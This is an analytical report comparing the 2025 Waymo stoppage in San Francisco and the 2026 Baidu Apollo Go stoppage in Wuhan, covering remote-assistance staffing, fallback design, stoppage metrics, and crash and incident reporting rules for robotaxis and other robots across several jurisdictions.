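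Remote driving needs far more people than remote advice. In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), one remote driver for every two lorries kept the average wait below 20 minutes. Waymo has one agent for every 43 cars, which is only possible because its staff mostly advise the cars. If an operator expected its staff to drive stranded cars out of the way during a city-wide stoppage, it would need many more people, or other road users would face long waits.

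With local fallback, a machine continues safely or gets out of the way without help from the cloud or a person. This reduces the load on remote staff when they are busiest, which shortens the queue for help and means each stopped car blocks fewer others. It requires more computing power and stored data on every machine, and a great deal of testing, including with the connection deliberately cut. A machine acting alone can also miss something a person might have noticed. A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while following its own rule for clearing the road.

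A fallback that every machine shares can also be a common cause of failure. If 200 robotaxis lose their connection and all pull into the nearest side street, they may block a fire engine. Operators can reduce this risk by reserving stopping places or sending cars away in small groups, but in either case the cars must have the plan stored before the connection fails.

After the fireworks, Lurie asked California to make companies demonstrate four capabilities before operating at major events. They would have to keep cars from remaining stranded in traffic lanes, adjust operations in real time, show local agencies what the fleet is doing, and prove their readiness in tests beforehand. As mayor, he has little power to impose this himself, because the state regulates robotaxis. An operator that can't yet meet such a standard can simply withdraw its cars before the crowd arrives, but it then loses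 the fares on one of the busiest nights of the year, and people who had counted on a ride home have to find another way.

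## Two robotaxi fleet stoppages, in San Francisco and Wuhan

In two incidents, much of a robotaxi fleet stopped at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars standing at dark traffic lights. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Waymo has published a partial account of its stoppage, while Baidu has published almost nothing. The two cases offer a small test of the claim that poor visibility makes cascading failures worse.

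### San Francisco, hour by hour

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases a car first sends a request to a remote assistance agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and it stays where it is until someone answers. Waymo (2026) reported in a 30 January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm on the day of the outage.

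The city's account comes from the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on emergency call, fire and transport records. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), reprinted from the San Francisco Chronicle, adds the mayor's text messages to Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana.

| Time | What happened | Account |
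|---|---|---|
| From noon | Waymo's cars meet dark signals, with no notable problems for the first few hours | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo blocking traffic, which firefighters have to move | SFMTA |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 3 pm | Emergency dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline for first responders | SFMTA |
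| 4 pm | Waymo tells the Chronicle that its cars are still serving the city | Mass Transit |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher asks Waymo to remove a car blocking Grant Avenue near a fire | SFMTA |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Mawakana about a car blocking a fire engine on Grant Avenue | Mass Transit |
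| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and hurries to park or recall its cars | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of robotaxi problems than at any other time that day | SFMTA |
| 8:24 pm | Mawakana tells the mayor that all the locations he reported are clear | Mass Transit |

Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

The two accounts differ most about the afternoon. Waymo noticed little wrong before 5 pm, but one of its cars was in a fire crew's way at 2:20 pm, and dispatchers were on the phone with the company from about 3 pm. The accounts could both be accurate. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so one blocked street would hardly affect the fleet's average, even though it matters a great deal to a fire crew.

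The city counted 42 reports of trouble with automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven, a stationary Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed for 41 minutes. SFMTA believes the count is far too low because staff were busy with emergencies. The fire department had 58% more calls than on an average day. SFMTA also acknowledges that the effect of the stranded cars is hard to separate from that of the power cut, which would have jammed many junctions anyway.

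First responders moved stalled automated vehicles in at least four incidents, according to city records, while Waymo knew of two. They could do this because the cars still have steering wheels and pedals. *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) warns that robotaxis built without human controls would have to be towed, which would make a fleet-wide failure much harder to clear.

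### What 1,593 stoppage events can show

Waymo reported in its filing 1,593 stoppage events in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. In more than 96% of them, the car resumed driving by itself, and people retrieved the car in the rest.

The measure comes from CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). A company must report an individual stoppage event if a car stops for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. The two minutes are counted from when the car stops, even if the stop was routine at first. A car that waits 70 seconds for cross traffic, then asks for help and gets an answer 55 seconds later, therefore has a 125-second stoppage event, while one that blocks the middle of a junction for 115 seconds waiting for an answer does not count. CPUC also collects monthly totals for stops of 30 seconds or more, but Waymo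 gave only the two-minute figure for the power cut.

The county transportation authority (SFCTA) mistook these events for individual cars when it wrote of "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at darkened intersections or in traffic lanes". This is impossible, because only 829 Waymos were in the area. There were 1.9 events per car on average, and the number of different cars that stopped could be anything up to 829. The data also don't fully support SFCTA's description of where the cars stopped, because Waymo's total includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle or at a congested merge.

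A similar slip may have affected the number of retrievals, which SFCTA reports as "at least 63". If more than 96% of the 1,593 events ended without retrieval, the figure should be "at most 63", unless SFCTA had another source. Some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way of traffic when staff collected them.

The count also leaves out how long the cars stood still. Every event lasted at least two minutes, so together they lasted at least

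$$1{,}593 \times 2 = 3{,}186 \text{ minutes} \approx 53 \text{ hours}$$

Over the 11 hours, that is an average of about five cars stopped at any moment. If the average event lasted 20 minutes instead, the average would be 48 cars. Both figures are consistent with everything Waymo disclosed.

Waymo's own objection to the measure, made in a footnote, is that without an expert reviewing each event by hand, nobody can be certain in every case that the car needed the help it received. For example, a car stuck behind a bus may ask for assistance just before the bus moves off. The agent answers, the car leaves, and the log looks the same as if the answer had got the car moving.

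This point is fair for some of the stops but weaker for cars waiting at dark signals. A car programmed to wait for confirmation can't proceed without it, even if a reviewer later decides that the junction was clear. Reviewers also wouldn't need to check all 1,593 events by hand. A random sample of 300 would be enough to estimate the share that needed help to within about five percentage points, and reviewing it would take 50 hours at ten minutes per event.

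In 2024, Waymo and an industry association warned CPUC that stoppage data could mislead the public, and CPUC called the concern "premature". SFCTA's mistake suggests that the warning was reasonable. But Waymo made misreading more likely by releasing totals without the details needed to interpret them. At a hearing on 9 January, its representative refused to give even the number of stalled vehicles or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later the company disclosed the totals voluntarily. San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, listed much of what was still missing. With the city's complaints and the questions Waymo declined to answer at a hearing on 2 March, the list is:

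- the number of confirmation requests, and how long the cars waited for answers
- the number of cars that stalled at dark junctions
- the average and longest stoppages, and how long retrievals took
- where the cars stopped in relation to emergency crews and public transport
- the ratio of remote staff to cars, and when Waymo would have more capacity for emergencies

Waymo's figure of about 70 remote agents is from February, so it doesn't settle how many were working that evening.

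Much of the missing information exists in a standard form. For each reportable event in passenger service, CPUC requires the company to report the coordinates, the start and end times, and whether the car blocked a lane, a junction, a transit vehicle or an emergency crew. If somebody had to go to the car, the company must also report when that person set out and arrived. San Francisco's emergency planners can't see these records because Waymo claims they are confidential, and CPUC left that question open when it adopted the rules.

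### Wuhan: what is known and what is guessed

Police in Wuhan began receiving calls at 8:57 pm about Apollo Go cars blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some had stopped on elevated expressways. Passengers could open the doors, but many were reluctant to step out into fast traffic.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that a 20-minute journey took one passenger, Lu Guanggu, nearly two hours. His car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The app continued to show the trip as active, and nobody answered his calls to customer service. After about 30 minutes, an automated voice in the car said the cause was a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded.

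Another passenger did reach an agent, according to an account in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The car's screen said staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody had come after ten, so the passenger pressed the emergency button and got through within seconds. The agent also blamed a network fault. 김 (2026), in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*, reports that the emergency call function failed in some cars and that other vehicles rear-ended stationary ones.

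The accounts of the cause come from sources of very different standing.

| Claim | Who made it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Cars stopped in the road and could not move, and nobody was hurt | Wuhan police | Official statement |
| The likely cause was a system failure | Wuhan police | Official, but preliminary |
| At least 100 cars stopped | A traffic police officer in a news video | An officer's remark |
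| There was a network fault | Automated message and customer service | What passengers were told, with no published finding behind it |
| The cars lost contact with Baidu's central systems | Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University | Expert conjecture |

Li and Woo (2026) report the officer's figure in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, and Wang reports Zhu's view. A reviewer can learn very little from the term "system failure", because it could refer to a fault in a server, a software update, a phone network or the cars' own software. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports analysts' broader guess that either a communication fault or a weakness in the algorithms had triggered a "safe stop".

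Over the following months, articles began to present the conjecture about a lost link as fact, without new evidence. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days after the stoppage, states without a source that the cars stopped because they had lost communication with the cloud platform. In September, FintecDaily called the event a cloud failure but reported in the same sentence that Baidu had not disclosed the cause.

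The conjecture is still plausible, because so many cars stopping together suggests a shared cause, and Baidu's own staff and messages blamed the network. But according to passengers, one emergency call connected within seconds and Lu's car moved after the emergency system responded, so at least some communication with the cars worked at those moments. The fault may have been in Baidu's servers rather than the phone network, or the connection may have started to recover. A faulty update sent to every car could also have produced a similar pattern. Baidu could probably tell which explanation is right by checking its connection records and comparing the software versions on the cars that stopped with those on the cars that didn't.

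No official cause appears to have been published. On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said that the findings and the company's corrections would be made public. FintecDaily reported on 5 September that Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, and that Apollo Go had not replied to questions a news outlet sent on 26 August. In November, the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu gave no cause beyond a "reported system failure".

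### China's response

Apollo Go suspended its service across Wuhan on 1 April. Later that month, the national government stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. Companies could not add robotaxis, start new test projects or expand to new cities. Three agencies also called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to carry out full reviews. Competitors Pony AI and WeRide said their existing services were running normally.

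The freeze had ended by late July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). On 3 August, 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that people could hail Apollo Go cars again in three Wuhan districts. FintecDaily found that passengers could complete trips in one of these districts, but those in another waited a long time without getting a car. The service also avoided the busy centre.

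China is also preparing a mandatory safety standard for automated driving. According to the commentary from 凤凰网科技, the draft completed on 16 June says that if communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car must carry out a reasonable control strategy using its own systems. It may not leave the problem to remote staff.

This requirement is sensible whatever happened in Wuhan, because communication will fail somewhere. But it would have prevented the stoppage only if the conjecture about the lost link is correct. If an update had broken the cars' own driving software, for instance, a rule about lost communication would have done little to prevent it.

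### Noticing the surge too late

Poor visibility could worsen a cascade because the operator notices it late, because people lose contact with each other during it, or because other operators never learn what went wrong. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

The best evidence that Waymo detected the problem late is that it later added internal alerts for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner. Its filing presents these alerts as a new capability, which suggests that Waymo had no such alert on 20 December.

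An alert at 5 pm might have brought the suspension forward by about 45 minutes, but it probably would not have helped the ambulance, which set out at 5:14. Suspending a service does not clear the streets at once, because cars still have to deliver their passengers and drive through the same jams. The city's reports peaked in the two hours after Waymo suspended service. A suspension at 3 pm would probably have helped much more.

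By 3 pm, however, Waymo already had several warnings. Its cars had been encountering dark traffic signals for three hours, its own facilities had lost power, and firefighters had moved one of its cars. At the March hearing, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, said the company did not immediately cancel trips and pause service because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. The Voice of San Francisco, which reported his explanation, adds that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had proved too optimistic. Together, these accounts suggest that Waymo knew about the power cut but expected it to end soon. A better alarm would therefore help only if the company had decided beforehand how to respond to it.

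Police in Wuhan learned of the stoppage from the public. Baidu has not said when its own staff noticed, so outsiders can't tell whether late detection made any difference.

### Losing contact during the stoppage

Lost contact clearly made the San Francisco stoppage worse. Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's first responder hotline. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one staff member was on the line for 53 minutes.

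In the case of the delayed ambulance, staff first called Waymo at 5:28 to ask it to move the car. They called again at 5:55 to ask when its field team would arrive. SFMTA says firefighters first try hand signals, then try to reach the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release the controls to the firefighters. Until someone answers, a crew may have no easy way to move the car themselves, even if it can still drive.

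The city also sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 asking companies to keep their cars away from the Grant Avenue fire, but at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold about the Waymo blocking the street. The mayor had more success texting the company's chief executive, but few emergency crews can do that. Even this route had gaps. Mawakana wrote at 8:24 that her staff had cleared the cars before 7 and had said they would inform him.

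Much of this was a staffing problem. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in remote assistance requests had also slowed its answers to the hotline. People obstructed by the cars needed answers while the cars themselves needed help, so Waymo was hardest to reach when its cars were causing the most trouble.

Loss of contact may have been even more important in Wuhan. If the conjecture about the cloud link is right, losing contact started the stoppage, because the cars needed the link to keep driving. It would also have prevented Baidu from seeing what its cars were doing.

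If the cars had been able to reach a safe stopping place without the link, most of the roads would have stayed clear, even though Baidu would still have been unable to see the cars. If Baidu had instead received perfect data from cars that couldn't move, the roads would still have been blocked, but staff could have sent the police an accurate map and told passengers how long they would have to wait. This would have made the stoppage shorter and less dangerous.

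### Lessons that stay with one company

The Wuhan stoppage came 101 days after the one in San Francisco. Waymo had already explained in its blog post of 23 December that a spike in requests created a backlog, and that the waiting cars added to the congestion. Cruise's stalled cars in North Beach in 2023 were another public example. Baidu's engineers had public warnings that a fleet depending on outside help could block a city. It isn't known whether they studied those warnings, so Wuhan isn't good evidence that secrecy at other companies caused the failure to be repeated.

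The lack of a published cause is a clearer problem for other operators. Local governments in China had to review their robotaxi services without a public account of the fault they were supposed to look for. An engineer at WeRide or Waymo can test what happens when the cloud link fails, but can't check for a specific server fault, update or design error that nobody has described publicly. The authorities may have shared more in private. A reviewer would need to find another operator that failed for the same undisclosed reason to show that secrecy had caused harm, and no such case is known.

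Missing information can also encourage people to draw the wrong lesson. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) blames centralised cloud systems for both stoppages. That could be right for Wuhan, but Waymo says its cars in San Francisco could reach their remote staff and had to wait for an answer. A second phone network on every car might help with a failure like Wuhan's, but would do almost nothing for one like San Francisco's.

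A company can also fail to apply a lesson it already has. On 8 June 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response, until the mayor sent a text. Six months later, the same thing happened on a larger scale. The city knew about the weakness, and Waymo presumably did too, so a lack of information does not explain why it remained.

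### The case for design and staffing

Many experts give visibility only a small role in explaining the two stoppages. In San Francisco, Waymo knew that signals were dark, received its cars' requests and could communicate with the cars. But too many cars would not proceed without an answer, and Waymo had too few people to respond. A clearer display of the queue would not have fixed that shortage. Koopman told Fortune that the stoppage was an "operational management failure", because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought it should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble.

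Waymo had designed its cars to make those requests. The company wrote in its blog post that it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that it was now changing them to suit its current scale. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued in the Chronicle that the cars could have avoided the jams if they had been allowed to act without the checks. That would have meant accepting more risk at each junction, where a mistake can injure someone. The checks were a reasonable precaution for one car but became a hazard when hundreds of cars requested them at once.

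In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith questions whether pausing in an active traffic lane should count as a minimal risk condition. He also suspects that robotaxi companies are poor at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. Some Waymos were blocking others, so answering the cars at the back of a line would achieve nothing until the car at the front got its answer. Smith was speculating about Waymo's system, but the problem of which car to answer first would exist however well the operator could see each car.

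Zhu makes a similar argument about Wuhan, saying the cars should ideally have pulled over instead of stopping in live lanes. The remedies also fit this explanation. China's draft standard requires the car to handle problems without help. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, and the cars there take this into account at dark signals. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the March hearing that these cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). Marking blackouts probably does more good than the new alerts, because it prevents requests that would otherwise form a queue.

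This explanation accounts for the start of both stoppages more convincingly than poor visibility does. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, the cars stopped because they were designed to stop when they had no answer or, perhaps, no connection. The explanation accounts less well for how long the trouble lasted, since dispatchers on hold could not get cars moved and passengers in Wuhan did not know whether to stay in their seats.

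Design and visibility are also less separate than the argument suggests. Blackout marking works only if Waymo notices the blackout and draws its boundary correctly. If the boundary is too small, cars outside it will still send requests. If the marking stays in place too long, cars may too readily cross a junction where the signals are working again but a camera has failed to detect them. Koopman's advice to suspend service early also depends on somebody noticing the trouble.

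Waymo might not have foreseen the problem from past records either. It wrote in its blog post that the confirmation checks had worked during smaller power cuts. Staff could presumably keep up with the requests then, so even perfect records of those outages could have made the system look safe. Testing the system with far more requests would have been more informative.

Waymo has minute-by-minute figures for requests and waiting times on 20 December but has not published them. They would show how much late detection mattered. An alarm could have given Waymo almost three hours' notice before it suspended service if waits had been growing since 3 pm, but 55 minutes at most if waits were normal until 5 pm and then jumped.

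## Reporting incidents to regulators and shared databases

Waymo did not have to report any of its 1,593 robotaxi stoppages in San Francisco to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, because a stoppage is not a crash. Reporting laws cover only certain events, and companies can keep the rest private. Which events must be reported varies between countries, and even more between types of machine.

### The US crash-reporting order

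NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) is the current version of a crash-reporting order that has applied to named manufacturers and operators since 2021. It covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance, which includes Tesla's Autopilot. A crash is reportable only if the system was engaged during the crash or at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

A company must report a crash within five calendar days of learning that somebody died or went to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated vehicles, the same deadline applies if a vehicle was towed away. The company must report less serious crashes of automated vehicles by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, it must still report the crash if its vehicle struck something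 or was the only one involved. For example, it doesn't have to report a crash in which another driver bumps its robotaxi at a traffic light and causes $600 of damage.

The definition of a crash includes collisions that the vehicle contributed to without touching anyone, but it excludes events with no collision. If a bus brakes hard for a robotaxi and the bus's passengers fall, as happened in Tallinn, the robotaxi's operator doesn't have to report it unless there is also an impact.

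Until June 2025, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that this required them to keep staff available every weekend and holiday, although the agency often didn't follow up until several days later. Companies had also complained that rushing caused errors. NHTSA adds that most companies contact it directly after a noteworthy crash. Cruise's one-day report omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian, which partly supports a longer deadline. But Cruise staff didn't mention the dragging when they met with NHTSA either, so direct contact is no substitute for a written report.

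NHTSA publishes a monthly data file that gives the month of each crash but not the day. Companies can ask it to withhold three fields: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. Withholding the software version is a serious problem because outside reviewers need it to recognise several crashes as one common-cause failure. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

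The order runs until April 2028. In May 2026, after receiving 14 comments, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to renew its approval for the data collection and left the requirements unchanged.

### California's rules since April 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to send the state the full content of their federal crash reports by the federal deadlines, even if NHTSA rescinds its order. The DMV can also demand video and sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. Companies must report their miles driven and each "immobilization" every quarter.

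The DMV previously learned about immobilisations only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The new reports should contain much of the information San Francisco lacked after the power cut. They give the length of each stop, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several cars from the same company were immobilised at once.

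However, the definition is narrow. A driverless car counts as immobilised only if it stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and has to be retrieved or driven away by a person at the scene or a remote driver. A car that waits an hour for advice and then drives off by itself doesn't qualify. The Assembly's paper uses the San Francisco power cut as an example of immobilisation, but at most 63 of the 1,593 stoppages would have met the new definition, because in the rest the car resumed by itself. The utilities regulator's separate stoppage reports would still cover the others, but Waymo wants to keep those reports confidential.

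California also collects reports of hard braking, which are similar to near-miss reports. Companies must report braking harder than 5 metres per second squared that lasts at least half a second and cuts the speed by 3 metres per second or more. The rule applies only to vehicles on a testing permit, on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, so it excludes commercial robotaxi service and many city streets.

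Since July 2026, police officers can issue a notice when an automated vehicle breaks a traffic law. The company then has 72 hours to forward it to the DMV. Few other rules require companies to report events in which nothing was hit, but this one applies only if an officer sees the violation. Because the police don't have to send the DMV a copy, the DMV has no easy way to discover that a company hasn't forwarded a notice.

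### The EU, the UN and the UK

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the aim as an early warning system that reveals harmful patterns. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. The requirement does not cover near misses, and the authorities have no duty to publish the reports.

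These duties are not yet in force. The European Commission's *AI Act* page on the draft guidance gives August 2026 as the starting date, but Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, has since set later fixed dates for high-risk systems, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The deadline for the stand-alone uses on the Act's list is now 2 December 2027, as *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms. For AI in regulated products, it is August 2028. The same regulation amends the Machinery Regulation, so makers of factory robots and humanoids have to read that law together with the AI Act. Robotaxis remain under vehicle law.

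Under the UN's vehicle rules, manufacturers report to the authority that approved the vehicle. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires them to monitor vehicles in use and report critical incidents. Regulation 171, on driver assistance, requires them to give notice "as soon as practical" of any safety-critical occurrence they learn of, if the system was on or had been on within the previous 5 seconds. The new Regulation 185, on driverless vehicles, adds a fuller system of in-service reporting. The UN guidelines behind it propose a report within a month of a safety-critical occurrence and a periodic report every year. The periodic reports can include technical failures and new hazards that haven't yet caused a collision.

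Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for independent investigation as well as company reports. Its statutory inspectors can enter premises and collect evidence to identify and reduce risks, but not to establish blame or liability. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify safety information in certain circumstances. These provisions would address a weakness in both the Cruise and Tesla cases, in which outsiders depended on the company to point out what mattered. The scheme is untested, because the government plans to implement the Act fully only in the second half of 2027.

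| Rules | What triggers a report or investigation | Deadline | What the public sees | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal order | Crashes with the system engaged | 5 days, or the 15th of the next month | Monthly data files with some fields withheld | In force |
| California DMV | The same crashes, plus immobilisations and miles driven | Federal deadlines for crashes, quarterly for the rest | Depends on what the DMV releases | In force |
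| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk AI | 2, 10 or 15 days | Nothing routinely | Delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Safety-critical occurrences, plus periodic reports | A month and a year in the UN guidelines | Little, as reports go to approval authorities | Expected in force in late January 2027 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Incidents that inspectors choose to investigate | None for the investigation | Inspectors' published reports | Full scheme planned for late 2027 |

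### Machines outside the road rules

When a robot kills or seriously injures a worker in an American factory or warehouse, the employer must report it to the workplace safety regulator, OSHA, regardless of who made the robot. The deadline is eight hours for a death and 24 hours for an amputation, the loss of an eye or an admission to hospital. OSHA publishes the non-fatal cases as severe injury reports. Nathan Sanders, Elif Şener and Karen Chen searched the reports for 2015 to 2022 and found 77 accidents involving robots. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of these accidents, which caused 66 injuries, mostly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots were involved in the other 23, which caused 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet.

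About ten accidents a year is strikingly low for a whole country, and the count is certainly incomplete. The federal data largely omit states that run their own workplace safety programmes, such as California, and workers whom a hospital treated and sent home. The reports have no dedicated fields for the robot's model, software version or operating mode, so researchers have to rely on the employer's short description. The reports also don't show how many robots were in use. If five employers each report one injury from the same faulty robot model, nothing in the data links the five reports.

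Makers of surgical robots have the widest reporting duty of any manufacturers discussed here. They must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries, normally within 30 days. They must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again, which in effect makes near-miss reporting compulsory. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

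Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed 10,624 MAUDE reports on robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013, covering 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. A rule that required reports only of harm would have excluded the malfunctions, about three quarters of the total. Many reports described broken or burnt pieces of instruments falling into the patient, or instruments moving unexpectedly. By estimating how many operations surgeons had performed, the team showed that the rate of deaths and injuries had stayed fairly steady since 2007, at about 83 per 100,000 operations, while robotic surgery was growing fast. But the reports seldom contain enough information to distinguish a fault in the robot from a surgeon's mistake or a complication of the illness. They usually omit the robot's logs and the surgeon's experience.

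Under the general US rules for small drones, the pilot must report within ten days any serious injury, loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to other people's property. Damage to the drone itself doesn't count towards the $500. The operator must also notify the NTSB immediately of a death, a serious injury, or substantial damage to a drone that has an airworthiness approval.

These systems mostly don't cover pavement delivery robots. NHTSA's order applies to motor vehicles made primarily for public roads, so it excludes robots built for pavements. Cities can require reporting in their permits, but no national US rule requires the operator to report a collision. A Starship robot in Arizona knocked down a woman who was at work. Her employer would have had to report the incident if she had been admitted to hospital, but nobody would have had to report it for a student admitted after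 the same collision.

A humanoid robot in a factory is subject to the same workplace rules as any other machine. A humanoid sold for home use is a consumer product, and in the United States its maker has 24 hours to report information suggesting a defect that could seriously hurt someone. That duty depends on whether the company itself judges that it has found a defect. The EU's product safety regulation requires manufacturers to report accidents in which a consumer product caused death or serious harm to health.

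| Event in the United States | National duty to report it |
|---|---|
| A robotaxi delays an ambulance for 40 minutes without touching anything | None |
| A robotaxi narrowly misses a child | None |
| A warehouse robot breaks a worker's wrist, and the hospital sends the worker home the same day | No severe injury report, only the employer's own records |
| A factory robot's arm swings through the place where a worker stood a second earlier | None |
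| A surgical instrument breaks and nobody is hurt | Yes, if a repeat would be likely to cause serious harm |
| A small drone crashes in an empty field | None under the general rules |
| A delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian on the pavement | None for the operator |
| A home humanoid drops a pan of boiling water and misses everyone | Only if it suggests a dangerous defect |

The first row is the most worrying because NHTSA already regards such events as a serious problem. In July 2026 it gave companies until the end of the month to present solutions (Popa, 2026, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*). But its crash order doesn't require companies to report these events unless there is a collision, so the reports collected under it cannot show whether the solutions worked.

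### Why counts mislead

The number of reports a regulator receives depends on much more than how safe the machines are. Roughly,

$$N = r \times E \times s \times k$$

where r is the true number of events per mile or hour, E the number of miles or hours, s the share of events that meet the reporting trigger, and k the share that the company finds out about. People usually want to know r, but a count gives them only N.

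NHTSA's order doesn't require companies to report how many miles they drive. The Assembly's paper lists 1,352 reported crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas since 2021, but these counts mostly reflect where the companies drive. A company that halved its crash rate while doubling its mileage would report the same number of crashes as before. California's quarterly mileage reports should make it possible to calculate rates there, but a rate of stoppages per mile can still mislead, because a car stranded for three hours adds no miles during that time.

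The last factor, k, makes companies with better records look more dangerous. Suppose two carmakers' systems each have 1,000 reportable crashes a year. One maker's cars transmit crash data automatically, so it learns of 900. The other relies on customer complaints and learns of 200. The first now looks four and a half times as dangerous. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns of this problem and notes that robotaxi companies tend to have much better data than makers of driver assistance. Comparing the two groups' totals is therefore almost meaningless. Similarly, when reports about the da Vinci surgical robot rose sharply around 2013, its manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, attributed the rise mainly to a change in how it reported malfunctions.

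It isn't obvious how to count fleet failures. Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's open problems whether to count one incident or many when the same failure recurs or one model's failure spreads across many deployments. The total for the San Francisco power cut differs greatly depending on the answer.

| Way of counting the San Francisco stoppage | Total |
|---|---|
| Crash reports required for the stoppages themselves | 0 |
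| Fleet-wide events | 1 |
| Complaints that the city logged | 42 |
| Immobilisations under the DMV's later definition | At most 63 |
| Different cars that stopped | Up to 829 |
| Stoppage events of two minutes or more | 1,593 |

All of these can be correct. An analyst who adds up individual stoppages will conclude that December 2025 was catastrophic, while one who counts crashes will conclude that nothing happened. The DMV's question about whether several cars were immobilised together helps, but a yes-or-no answer can't show which reports belong to the same event. Putting a shared event number and the software version on every report would let analysts count events and measure the size of each.

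### Two databases and one stoppage

Public databases can cover machines and countries that reporting laws miss. For example, the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public, records the Wuhan stoppage as Incident 1460, a single entry that covers at least 100 vehicles and has three media reports attached. A 2024 collision in which a Baidu robotaxi caused a pedestrian minor injuries is also a single entry, Incident 821. Counting entries therefore gives equal weight to the stoppage and the collision.

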